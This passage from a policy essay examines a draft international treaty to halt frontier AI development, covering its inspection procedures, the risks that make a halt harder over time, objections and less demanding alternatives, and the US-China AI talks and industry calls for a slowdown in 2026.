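The draft's procedure for suspected secret sites has a more basic weakness, which is that the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Any member could request a surprise inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. But the treaty's Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China, would first have to approve the inspection unanimously. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, handles this better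 by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. In practice the two powers would depend heavily on their own spies, and other countries would have to trust what the two powers reported.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also worked on the draft, asks what could make a halt impossible if governments wanted one later, without assuming that they want one today. He groups the dangers into hardware, methods, models and politics.

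Chips become harder to control as they spread to more owners and countries, especially if smugglers leave no records. Governments may make this worse by stockpiling chips at military sites before a ban. Barnett considers widespread dispersal difficult to reverse. Progress in training methods is almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget what they have learned. If the methods improved enough to train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, limits based on compute would stop working.

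A dangerous model would be a problem even if its developer never released it. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A government could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had. Inspectors would then have to monitor much smaller clusters, and check how people use models as well as how they train them. Barnett thinks control could become effectively impossible if someone published the weights.

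Barnett thinks political obstacles such as corporate lobbying and states' refusal of inspections are reversible, because leaders can change their minds. He worries more that economies will come to depend on continued AI progress, that development will spread to more countries, or that the United States and China will go to war.

He recommends that governments act now in five ways:

- Find out where existing AI chips are, and require new ones to report their location.
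- Keep chip manufacturing in a few countries that would be likely to accept inspections.
- Pay for research on monitoring what chips do.
- Make developers report their models' abilities and serious incidents, and protect employees who report problems.
- Begin exchanging information with rival powers, such as the locations of large data centres.

Most of these measures would be useful even to a government that never wanted a halt. The Chip Security Act would help with the first, and US export controls already help with the second. But Barnett would also discourage direct chip sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large cloud companies. Five American companies already own most of the world's AI compute, so this would make everyone else more dependent on them. A hospital or university that wants its own machines for privacy would have good reason to object.

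Barnett concedes that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and therefore advises acting early. That is reasonable for measures that impose little burden, such as keeping records. It is a weaker argument for burdensome measures, because the same uncertainty could justify almost any restriction at any time.

### Objections to the treaty

**States will refuse inspections.** Barnett answers this objection by noting that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. Scher and colleagues add that international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras. These examples show that rivals can accept inspectors when both want an agreement. But the superpowers had far more warheads than they needed, and warheads earn no money. AI data centres hold customers' data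 and trade secrets, and each government hopes that AI will give it a military advantage. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a treaty does not exist, and expect it to appear only if leaders become much more afraid of AI.

**The limits would stop useful work.** The draft lets people use existing models and exempts safe applications, so much of AI's present value would survive. The main loss would be whatever better general-purpose models might have contributed to science, medicine and the economy, possibly for decades. Specialised research would suffer too. The developers of Evo 2 would have needed an exemption that either the United States or China could veto. Whether the treaty is worth these losses depends mostly on how likely human extinction is and how much a halt would reduce that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can reasonably accept very large losses, but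 the limits look wildly excessive to someone who puts it near zero.

**Control on this scale is unrealistic or oppressive.** Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues that AI can't be separated from computing in general, so governing one would mean controlling the other. Parts of the draft treaty support his argument. Members could not freely sell non-members any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which includes the main chip in a modern phone. They would also monitor researchers' jobs and ban some teaching.

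Scher and colleagues reply that very few individuals own 16 H100s, and that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. They also argue that continuing as we are is more likely to lead to tyranny, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could gain unrivalled power. This second argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is close. Scher and colleagues do have a good answer to the fear of surveillance at home, which is that they limit research partly so that governments never need to monitor consumer computers. But this protects most people's privacy by taking away some researchers' freedom, and it fails if the research continues in secret.

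**Many small sites can train one model together, which weakens limits on cluster size.** This is a reason for the draft treaty to restrict research on such training methods as well as hardware.

### Less demanding designs

A treaty could leave more of the work to national governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would check whether each country had adequate rules for AI and enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Similarly, a country can already restrict flights by airlines whose home government does not supervise them properly.

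Restricting trade with uncertified countries would give a small team's home government a motive to act on harm its developers cause abroad, without requiring foreign inspectors in every data centre. But trade restrictions work best on goods that pass through customs or companies that send invoices, and a free download involves no customs check or invoice. A certified country with excellent laws could also fail to notice a small project.

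An agreement could instead include only the countries with leading developers. One between just the United States and China would cover most of the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. They consider this a reason to demand a global treaty. But two years would be roughly three to six times as long as open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking, and defenders could do a great deal in that time.

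*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would apply to chips and their buyers. It includes chips that stop at a set amount of training, licences for using them and a worldwide register. An expert panel would lower the compute limit as methods improved. The proposal would interfere less with research than the draft treaty, but the falling limit would eventually reach small developers.

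### Talks and calls for a slowdown in 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and that China's version of the agreement just says "AI". The name therefore does not mean that the two governments share Scher and colleagues' fears.

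Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government's published summary of their AI agreement restricts what developers may do. The two countries also planned to share methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). As of 17 November, the next round of talks was still due, and neither side had explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported. It would be useful to know whether publishing a model like GLM-5.3 would count as an incident, since two weeks' warning could help defenders.

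Scher and colleagues describe a path to their treaty that begins with joint declarations and secure communication channels. Next, the two countries would tell each other about their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. Only after that would they negotiate a ban. The September agreement covers part of the first step.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call.

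In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require outside tests of frontier models and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control.

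Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Because one company's delay does little while its competitors continue, those who want a longer pause keep calling for international agreements.

None of these efforts would affect small developers much. The US-China talks impose no duties on them, and Amodei's proposed law is for frontier companies. The draft treaty would bind some of them, such as the organisers of Covenant-72B, but it would not apply to someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on a few rented chips unless that took more than 10^22 FLOP.
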